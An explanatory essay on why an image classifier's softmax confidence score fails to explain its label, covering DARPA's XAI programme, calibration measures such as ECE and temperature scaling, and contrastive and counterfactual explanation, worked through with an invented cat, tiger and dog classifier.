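# Why a classifier's confidence score is a poor explanation, and how contrastive and counterfactual questions are answered

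## How an image classifier arrives at "cat, 82 per cent"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Many classifiers also give a number, which most people take as a degree of confidence. Neither the class nor the number explains why the classifier chose that class. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to supply that explanation.

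A slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) illustrates the problem. It comes from a progress briefing by David Gunning, who ran the XAI programme at DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the half headed "Today", a trained system receives a photograph and outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)". A user with a task to do is shown beside it with six questions. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?". The user also wants to know when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

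In the half headed "Tomorrow", the output is still "cat", but it comes with a short list of features (fur, whiskers and claws) and a picture of an identifying feature. The user's questions are replaced by statements, including "I understand why" and "I understand why not". The second statement is hard to believe, because tigers also have fur, whiskers and claws, so the list doesn't help a user who wondered why the output wasn't "tiger".

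The six questions predate the cat example. Gunning (2016) listed them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, where the output was simply a "Decision or Recommendation". He meant them for any system whose advice a person has to act on.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), is equally broad. Its intended user is someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the rationale for them, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity in a large body of data for further investigation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 article that reprints the cat slide, add that such software often raises false alarms, so the analyst must decide which recommendations to pursue. They also report that DARPA defines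 explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future.

None of this meant throwing the number away. In DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the agency told bidders that it expected a system to convey its uncertainties and confidence level as well, since these help the user see where the system is strong and where it is weak. The user would be an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. An explanation did not have to persuade that person that it was correct; it had to provide "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". So a figure like .93 was part of what DARPA wanted. The complaint was that it came alone. (Users seem to have agreed, at least about their tastes: Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*,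 reported near the programme's end that they preferred decisions with explanations to decisions without.)

DARPA attributes the lack of reasons partly to the success of machine learning. Early AI systems drew logical inferences over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a record of their steps could serve as the basis for an explanation. But those systems were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The machine-learning models that overtook them construct their own internal representations from data. These models work better, but their steps are arithmetic and don't provide a similarly readable record.

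### Features and weights

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. Krishna (2025), in *Loss Functions*, a university lecture on image classification, uses ten classes and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. The simplest classifier has one weight for every pairing of an input number with a class, so 30,720 weights in all. To score a class, the program multiplies each input number by the class's weight for it, adds up the products, and then adds the class's bias, a number that does not depend on the picture.

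Krishna works this through for a toy picture of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat bias is 1.1:

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The dog weights give the same four pixels a score of 437.9, so this classifier strongly favours dog. The second pixel lowers the cat score the most, because it is bright and its cat weight is negative.

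A feature is any measured property of the input that enters a sum like this one. In Krishna's example the features are raw pixel values, but a deep neural network has many layers of calculation between the pixels and the final sum. Another of Gunning's slides shows the usual picture, in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units further along to more complex structures, and units in the last layers to abstract concepts. The final step is commonly still a weighted sum, but of these late features instead of pixels. The late features have no labels, which makes the result hard to explain. One of them may respond to something like whiskers without anyone having designed it to do so.

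A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over many labelled pictures to give the correct labels a higher probability. The procedure isn't designed to favour features of the cat, such as whiskers, over features of its surroundings, such as a sofa. If the cats in the training pictures tend to lie on sofas, a positive weight from sofa to cat helps to get the labels right, and training may well produce one.

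### Logits and softmax

A classifier's raw score for a class is called a logit. Logits are hard for a user to interpret. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Chicken is ahead, but it is not obvious by how much, because the three logits add up to 3.5 instead of 1, and logits can also be negative, like the earlier cat score of −96.8.

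Softmax is the formula that turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For k classes with logits z₁ to zₖ, the softmax probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential is positive whatever the logit, so no class ends up below zero. Dividing by the total makes the shares sum to one. The ranking of the classes stays the same throughout, but the gaps stretch, since each extra point of logit multiplies the exponential by about 2.7.

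The confidence score is the softmax probability of the class that the model ranks first, even if that class is wrong. In an example from Krishna's lecture, a picture of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for cat, and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier therefore outputs a wrong label with a confidence score of 0.87. The weights in the example are only illustrative, so it isn't evidence of how often real classifiers do this, but it shows that the formula allows a wrong label to get a high score.

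Krishna introduces softmax with the words "Want to interpret raw classifier scores as probabilities", and "want" is apt because the formula guarantees only that the numbers have the form of probabilities. Only a check against real pictures can show whether a classifier is right 87 times in 100 when it outputs 0.87.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Real networks are too large to follow on paper, so this example uses an invented one with made-up numbers. It has three classes (cat, tiger and dog) and three features, and its biases are all zero. Its features are named for convenience, but a real network's features don't come with names.

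The input is a photograph of a tabby cat on a sofa. An earlier stage of the program has measured how strongly each feature is present, and the table lists these strengths and the weights.

| Feature | Strength in the photograph | Cat weight | Tiger weight | Dog weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and fur | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stripes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sofa | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

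A feature with a positive weight raises the score of the class, and a larger weight raises it more. The −0.5 means that a sofa lowers the score for tiger, and the zero means that stripes don't affect the score for dog.

Multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up gives the logits:

- Cat: 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 3.0 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 5.5
- Tiger: 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.5
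- Dog: 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 1.0 + 0 + 2.0 = 3.0

Softmax does the rest. The three exponentials add up to 297.9, and each class's probability is its share of that total.

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.5 | 244.7 | 244.7 / 297.9 = 0.82 |
| Tiger | 3.5 | 33.1 | 33.1 / 297.9 = 0.11 |
| Dog | 3.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 / 297.9 = 0.07 |

Cat comes first, its probability is the confidence score, and the screen reads "cat, 82 per cent".

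### The vocabulary of explanation

An attribution divides a model's output among the input features or concepts that contributed to it. For example, the calculation above divides the cat logit of 5.5 into 3.0 from whiskers and fur, 0.5 from stripes and 2.0 from the sofa. This split is easy to read off because the logit is a single weighted sum. A network of many layers requires an attribution method to find the split, and different methods can give different results.

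In the philosophy of explanation, the fact is the outcome somebody wants explained, here cat, and the foil is the alternative they compare it with, such as tiger. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why the fact rather than the foil?". DARPA's contractors considered something similar early on. Gunning's 2017 briefing lists four modes of explanation from the team at Raytheon BBN: statements in ordinary language, visualisations that highlight parts of the data, examples of specific cases, and rejections of alternative choices, which argue against the less preferred answers.

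A counterfactual explanation states or shows what change to the input would have produced a different output. For example, the classifier would have labelled the tabby "tiger" if its stripes had been much stronger. Gunning and Aha describe a project at Charles River Analytics that used a related method. The team looked inside a trained model for concepts that matched ones a user would recognise, systematically added and removed them, and built a causal model of how the output responded.

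Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because both involve an outcome that did not happen. A contrastive explanation can compare cat with tiger on the original photograph, whereas a counterfactual explanation needs a second photograph, or at least a description of one.

### What the user knows, and what nobody has asked yet

If the screen shows only the top class and its score, the user knows that the classifier ranked cat first and gave all the other classes together 18 per cent. A user with many pictures to check might sensibly start with the low-scoring ones, provided the scores are reliable.

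The user does not know that tiger came second, or that the sofa added 2.0 points to the cat logit. That is over a third of the logit and four times what the stripes added. This hardly matters to somebody sorting holiday photographs, but it would matter a good deal to DARPA's analyst, who has to decide whether to act on a recommendation.

Of the six questions on Gunning's slide, the ones about success, failure and trust concern how the classifier performs over many pictures, so the confidence score for one picture cannot answer them alone. Nor does the score show where an error came from, which a user needs some idea of to correct it. Answering "Why did you do that?" requires at least an attribution. "Why not something else?" has no definite answer until the user names the alternative. It could be a tiger or a dog, and the stripes that matter when comparing a cat with a tiger may have little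 to do with comparing it with a dog.

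## What a confidence score measures and what it leaves out

When a classifier outputs "cat, 82 per cent", it may be right much more or less often than 82 times in 100. Engineers can measure this mismatch and often correct it, but even an accurate probability doesn't explain why the classifier chose cat.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Written out, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies, for every p between 0 and 1,

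P(the label is correct, given a confidence of p) = p

Calibration is a condition on groups of predictions. A picture of a tabby on a sofa either shows a cat or doesn't, so nobody can check its confidence score of 0.82 from that picture alone. A tester has to collect many pictures that scored about 0.82 and count how many the classifier got right.

Few pictures score exactly the same, so testers sort predictions into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the pictures:

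ECE = sum over bins of (pictures in bin / all pictures) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the invented classifier labels 200 new photographs, with these made-up results:

| Confidence bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.84 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.0300 |
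| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.0250 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0575, or 5.75 per cent. The tabby's score falls in the 0.8 to 0.9 bin. A user who trusted the scores in that bin would expect 42 of the 50 labels to be correct, but only 36 are. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, as it does here, and underconfident when its accuracy exceeds its confidence.

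The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes reporting the two parts separately, which here would give 0.055 of overconfidence and 0.0025 of underconfidence. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) warn in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that the estimate is also highly sensitive to the choice of bins. Merging the two lower bins above would cut the ECE from 0.0575 to 0.0525 without changing any predictions, because a small gap in one direction would cancel part of a larger gap in the other.

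Even perfect calibration doesn't establish that a score depends on anything in the photograph. Suppose half the pictures in an album show cats, 30 per cent dogs and 20 per cent tigers. A program that outputs "cat, 50 per cent" for every picture, regardless of its content, is right half the time and so is perfectly calibrated. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic make the point in general form, with a model that returns the overall class frequencies whatever the input.

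### High scores for meaningless images

The best-known early evidence against confidence scores came from images that people wouldn't recognize as pictures of anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated them in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with an evolutionary algorithm, which altered images at random and kept an altered image whenever a network gave it a higher score for some class than it had given any previous image.

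Every run against a network trained on handwritten digits took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the program altered pixels independently, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99 per cent. A version that drew patterns with symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as similar to the figure for natural images.

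The regular patterns also give some idea of what the network was responding to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the score a little. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the program needed only features that distinguish a class from other classes, and could leave out everything else typical of it.

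Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. ImageNet has many pictures of them, so the network may have overfitted less. Or the many similar breeds may have competed for the same softmax probability, which makes it hard for an image to score high for one breed and low for all similar breeds.

The images Nguyen and colleagues found show that a score of 99 per cent doesn't guarantee the presence of something a person would recognise. But the researchers searched for high scores on purpose, so their results don't measure how often a network mistakenly gives an ordinary photograph a high score.

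Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result that needs no search. It covers networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. As long as the same units are passing numbers on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per class plus a constant, much like the invented classifier. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own set of weights.
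2. Take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region the logit of class k is α × (weights of k applied to x) + a constant. The gap between two classes' logits then grows in proportion to α, and softmax pushes the leading class's probability towards 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, and it holds for almost every starting input. The effect appears in the invented classifier when all three of the tabby's feature strengths are scaled up, which leaves the proportions of fur, stripes and sofa unchanged. Doubling them gives logits of 11, 7 and 6 and raises the cat probability from 0.82 to 0.98. Tripling them raises it to 0.997.

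Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Softmax alone doesn't cause the problem. They also prove that the radial basis function network, an older design that also uses softmax, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data.

### Overconfident networks, then underconfident ones

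Ordinary photographs of the kind a network was trained for are a fairer test. In a much-cited 2017 study, Guo and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85 per cent. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53 per cent, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Across most of the datasets and models they tried, the ECE was between 4 and 10 per cent.

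They suggest a mechanism but don't claim to have proved the cause. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still raise the probabilities of the correct labels by making the network more confident, and a large network has plenty of room to do this. In one run, the probabilities on new pictures got worse late in training while the share of wrong labels fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

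The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training. With T = 2, the tabby's logits of 5.5, 3.5 and 3.0 become 2.75, 1.75 and 1.5, and "cat, 82 per cent" becomes "cat, 60 per cent". The order of the classes never changes, so the accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent.

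It would be out of date, however, to say simply that neural networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) returned to the question with newer models, and found accuracy and calibration improving together. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then tested a later generation on ImageNet and found the two diverging again, but in a new way:

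| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (recent) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt was the more accurate model and the worse calibrated, because it was underconfident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77 per cent while it was right 86 per cent of the time. The two other recent models in the study, BEiT and EVA, also tended towards underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, and they list the models' design, their pretraining data and their training methods as candidates. (They also used bins holding equal numbers of pictures, whereas Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, so small differences between the two studies' figures mean little.)

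An underconfident model's calibration can even improve as image quality falls. Hekler and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. As the corruption got heavier, calibration error rose in the older models but fell in the recent ones. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of the recent models' initial underconfidence. Correcting the scores on clean photographs removes that underconfidence, so it no longer counteracts the effect of corruption. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two heaviest levels of corruption.

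Measurements from 2026 don't settle on one direction of error either:

- In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), brain-scan classifiers were underconfident on validation data. Their training had used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100 per cent. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in eight of nine runs, but the temperatures, fitted to easy scans, made the scores too high on a harder test set.
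- CLIP is a model that matches pictures to text. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, after tuning, it was underconfident on the classes used for the tuning and overconfident on new ones.
- *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) gives a Vision Transformer with ordinary training an ECE of 1.92 per cent on a ten-class task and 9.56 per cent on a hundred-class task.

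The largest calibration errors in these recent studies appear when the pictures differ from the training pictures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained models on satellite and aerial images. On two of the datasets, where every model received the same colour bands, moderately heavy simulated cloud raised the average ECE from 0.023 to 0.44 for models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling could not reverse these increases.

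In the same study, the models could abstain when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud they were right only about 15 per cent of the time, yet they hardly ever abstained. A user who planned to check only the low-scoring pictures would have checked almost none.

A displayed confidence of 82 per cent has no fixed meaning across classifiers. Testing a particular classifier on pictures like the ones it will receive can show what its score means, but the result holds only while the pictures stay similar.

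### In defence of the score

Confidence scores are less arbitrary than the fooling images suggest. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that they are fairly good at spotting pictures of an unfamiliar kind. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Plain softmax confidence gets between 75 and 99 per cent, depending on the network and the pictures, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar pictures typically add only 1 to 5 points.

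AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A badly calibrated classifier can therefore still rank the doubtful pictures near the bottom, which is all a user needs to decide what to check first.

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why this works, one of which concerns the final layer's weights. Training tends to give the classes weights of similar size that point in evenly spread directions, and it moves the training pictures well away from the boundaries where two classes tie. This leaves a wide low-confidence zone around the boundaries where unfamiliar pictures can land. To test this, they trained small networks on three digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. With the final weights frozen in awkward arrangements, the networks still labelled about 99.5 per cent of digits correctly, but they were much worse at flagging the clothes as unfamiliar.

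The other reason is that a deep network's late features respond to whatever separates the training classes. An unfamiliar picture usually contains little of that, or contains it in odd combinations, so its late features are weaker. Halving all the tabby's feature strengths halves its logits, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2 and lowers the confidence to 0.60.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which covers inputs scaled up without limit. Such scaling makes the features stronger, while the unfamiliar pictures that Pearce and colleagues considered, which have ordinary pixel values, tend to make them weaker. The second case is more relevant to someone using a classifier on photographs.

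The defence does not cover images designed to deceive, however, and at an AUROC of 75 per cent the unfamiliar picture still gets the higher score in about one of every four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Pearce and colleagues traced most of the failures of softmax confidence in their experiments to unfamiliar pictures that produced nearly the same late features as familiar ones, so the final layer gave them nearly the same score.

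### Two photographs with the same probabilities

Even different features can give the same score. Suppose the invented classifier receives a second photograph, with feature strengths of 0.5 for whiskers and fur, 4 for stripes and 4 for sofa. It might show a striped blanket, a bit fluffy, on a very large sofa. The logits are:

- Cat: 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 + 1.0 × 4 = 0.75 + 2.0 + 4.0 = 6.75
- Tiger: 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.75 + 6.0 − 2.0 = 4.75
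- Dog: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 + 1.0 × 4 = 0.25 + 0 + 4.0 = 4.25

Each logit is exactly 1.25 higher than the tabby's, which makes every exponential about 3.5 times as large. This factor cancels in the softmax division, so the probabilities are exactly the same as the tabby's, at 0.82 for cat, 0.11 for tiger and 0.07 for dog.

The evidence is very different, as the make-up of the cat logit shows:

| Photograph | From whiskers and fur | From stripes | From sofa | Cat logit |
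|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | 3.0 (55%) | 0.5 (9%) | 2.0 (36%) | 5.5 |
| Striped blanket on a sofa | 0.75 (11%) | 2.0 (30%) | 4.0 (59%) | 6.75 |

Over half of the tabby's cat logit comes from its whiskers and fur, while over half of the blanket's comes from the furniture. A user who saw this table would probably trust only the tabby's label, but the screen shows "cat, 82 per cent" for both.

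Many other combinations of feature strengths give the same probabilities as these two photographs. Starting from the tabby, any change that adds stripes and sofa in the ratio 3 to 2, and removes half as much whiskers and fur as it adds stripes, leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the strengths 1.25, 2.5 and 3, halfway between the two photographs, give the same probabilities. In general, the probabilities of k classes determine only the k − 1 differences between their logits. In a network with ten classes and 512 late features, those features could vary in 503 independent directions without changing the output, although real photographs may not reach every combination.

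A user who sees only the list of probabilities can't work backwards to the feature strengths. An engineer with the weights and the unrounded probabilities might be able to if the network has more classes than late features, but the engineer would then be computing an attribution from inside the model.

Better calibration doesn't help either. The tabby and the blanket fall into the same bin, and the tester counts one correct label and one wrong one without asking what produced them. If 82 per cent of the labels in that bin are correct, the classifier is perfectly calibrated there, even though it mislabels the blanket. Temperature scaling can't separate the two pictures, because the gaps between their logits are identical. With T = 2, both become "cat, 60 per cent". No other correction that uses only the probabilities can separate them either.

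### What the full list adds

The full list of probabilities is still more informative than the top score alone, because it shows which alternatives came closest. If cat has 0.82, tiger could have 0.17 and dog 0.01, or the reverse.

The confidence scores also show how close the cat and tiger logits were. The tabby's cat probability is about 7.4 times its tiger probability, and 7.4 is about e squared, so the cat logit was about 2 points above the tiger logit. Finding how much the fur, the stripes and the sofa each contributed to those 2 points takes a separate calculation using the features and weights.

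A user who relies on the smaller numbers needs a stricter kind of calibration. The ECE described above checks only the top class. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic distinguish this from strong calibration, which requires every number on the list to match how often its class occurs among pictures given the same scores. For example, 11 per cent of all the pictures that get 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07 should show tigers. A classifier can pass the top-class check but fail this one if it gives dogs the probability that belongs to tigers. That error would matter to a zookeeper who shuts the gate whenever the chance of a tiger is above one in ten.

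## Why questions and the alternatives they imply

Gunning's slide lists "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" as separate questions, but many philosophers would treat them as one. They hold that "why P?" is usually short for "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, so a person who asks "why cat?" has another answer in mind, such as tiger. If they are right, an explanation of the label "cat" can be correct and still fail to answer the question, because it addresses the wrong foil.

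### Hidden contrasts

The usual argument for this view relies on examples. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells two of the best known. In one, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the priest had wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

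The other example comes from Bas van Fraassen's work of 1980. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean any of these:

- Why did he eat it rather than throw it away?
- Why did he eat the apple rather than another fruit?
- Why did Adam eat it rather than Satan?

If someone asks why Adam ate the apple, "because he was hungry" could explain why he didn't throw it away, but not why he preferred it to a pear. It explains why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it only if Satan wasn't hungry. Van Fraassen concluded that the question alone doesn't settle what needs explaining. It also needs a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that did not come true. If a classifier labels a photo of a cat on a sofa "tabby", the contrast class might contain tiger, dog or both.

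Often only the context supplies the contrast. Hilton (1991) uses the example of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the implied contrast is with North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 the Americans had no nuclear retaliation to fear. That answer would be useless to someone who wondered why the Americans didn't keep using conventional bombs.

Contrasts also help people choose among an event's causes, since there are far too many to list. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018), mentions a story about a car accident that is a few paragraphs long and has a causal diagram with over 20 events and 30 causes. People cite only one or two of the causes. Germund Hesslow argued that this choice isn't arbitrary, because people explain differences between objects.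 In his scheme, they explain why an object has a property that the objects in a reference class lack. The best explanation identifies the most differences between the object and that class.

An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller also reports, supports the idea. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained the category concentrated on features that set the categories apart.

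### The Difference Condition

Peter Lipton turned this idea into a rule in his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*. Under his Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and, as Miller quotes it, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The history of not-Q is what actually happened in the case where Q did not occur.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates the rule with two men, Smith and Jones. Smith has paresis, a disease caused by untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, then his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of his paresis. Lipton compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause by comparing two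 cases that differ in only one relevant respect.

He defends the rule against two rivals. One is the exclusion model, in which an explanation gives the causes of P and adds that P ruled out Q. This doesn't fit the case of Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness didn't protect Jones from anything. The model also gives the same answer for every foil that P rules out. An image classifier outputs one top label, so "cat" rules out every other label, and "why cat rather than tiger?" would get the same answer as "why cat rather than dog?"

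The philosopher David Lewis gives the other rival account in *Causal Explanation*, where he separates plain why-questions from contrastive ones. The answer to a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", must give a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. On this account, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, because it wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass this test if Oxford had also invited Lewis, but it would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The Difference Condition handles this case correctly because it requires the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, to be absent.

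Much here depends on which absence counts as "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence is irrelevant. Lipton admits that he has no general rule for picking the right absence, a difficulty that *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) takes up. Lipton also leaves open what to do when there are several differences and some favour the foil. In the invented classifier, for example, the tabby's stripes favour tiger and its sofa favours cat.

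His other difficulty is that sometimes there is only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. A user with a single photograph also has no second case for comparison.

### Beetles, spiders and flies

Miller applies the theory to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods, using a simplified table of their features:

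| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "beetle" and someone asks, "Why beetle rather than spider?" "Because it has six legs" answers the question, and the explanation can leave out the eyes and wings. Bees and flies also have six legs, so the answer doesn't distinguish a beetle from them, but it doesn't need to because the question is only about spiders.

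If the foil changes to fly, the legs no longer help explain the answer. The only difference left in the table is that a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five. If the foil is bee, the stinger, the eyes or the wings would each be enough to answer the question.

The table also shows where Hesslow and Lipton differ. A beetle differs from a spider in legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings. Hesslow's standard favours mentioning all four differences, whereas any one of them could satisfy Lipton's Difference Condition. A single difference is easier to take in, but listing all four gives a better idea of how strongly the features support classifying the animal as a beetle.

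Lipton held that a contrastive explanation is generally easier to give than a complete one. Miller illustrates this with the beetle, but the fly is a better example, because no single feature separates it from all three alternatives, while the number of eyes alone separates a beetle from its three. A fly's legs rule out spider, its eyes rule out beetle and its lack of a stinger rules out bee. A user who names one foil can therefore get a one-feature answer, which a user who just asks "why fly?" cannot.

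### One picture or two

The table leaves the word "cause" vague. Miller recommends a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which uses structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables with a formula for each one that depends on others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a particular setting of those values is called a context. For an image classifier, the context is one photograph. The photograph determines the feature strengths, which determine the logits, which determine the label.

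In Miller's informal version, some feature values are an actual cause of a label if they meet three conditions:

1. The photograph really has those values, and the classifier really outputs that label.
2. With some other values in their place, the classifier would not have output that label.
3. The set of values contains nothing irrelevant.

In the invented classifier, reducing the tabby's sofa strength from 2 to 0 changes the label from cat to tiger, with logits of 3.5 for cat, 4.5 for tiger and 1.0 for dog. Whiskers and fur together supply 3.0 of the cat logit's original 5.5 points, but setting both to 0 doesn't change the label. The logits are then 2.5 for cat, 0.5 for tiger and 2.0 for dog.

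Under this definition, the new value only has to produce a label other than cat. An answer to "why cat rather than tiger?" needs a new value that produces tiger in particular, and it should give both the actual value and the new one. One answer is that the sofa strength was 2 rather than 0. Another is that the stripe strength was 1 rather than 4, since a strength of 4 would give tiger 8 points and cat 7. The question compares the actual label of one photograph with a label that the classifier never output.

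A user might instead have two photographs and ask why the classifier labelled this one "cat" but that one "tiger". The classifier actually produced both labels, and the explainer can't choose the alternative values because they come from the other photograph. Suppose that photograph shows a tiger on grass, with strengths of 2 for whiskers and fur, 3 for stripes and 0 for sofa. Its logits are 4.5 for cat, 7.5 for tiger and 1.0 for dog. Whiskers and fur are the same in both photographs, so only the stripes and the sofa can explain the difference. The sofa matters more, because removing it from the tabby's photograph is enough to produce "tiger", while giving the tabby the tiger's stripes only produces a tie at 6.5.

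Miller cites a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes these questions. A P-contrast asks why an object has one property rather than another, and an O-contrast asks why two objects have different properties. The classification also includes a T-contrast, which asks why the same object has different properties at different times. For example, a user might ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" last week but "tiger" after a software update.

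Lipton thinks people often ask about two cases as a substitute for asking about one. They compare Smith with Jones because they can't observe what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. This obstacle largely disappears with a classifier, because an engineer can change one value, leave everything else alone and run it again.

### Foils and counterfactuals

In the tabby example the foil is the label "tiger", and the counterfactual is the photograph with its sofa strength set to 0. Miller uses the words in this way: a foil is an outcome that did not occur, and a counterfactual is a case in which a cause did not occur. He warns that some writers call the foil "the counterfactual case". (His own list of main findings does it too, describing foils as counterfactual cases.)

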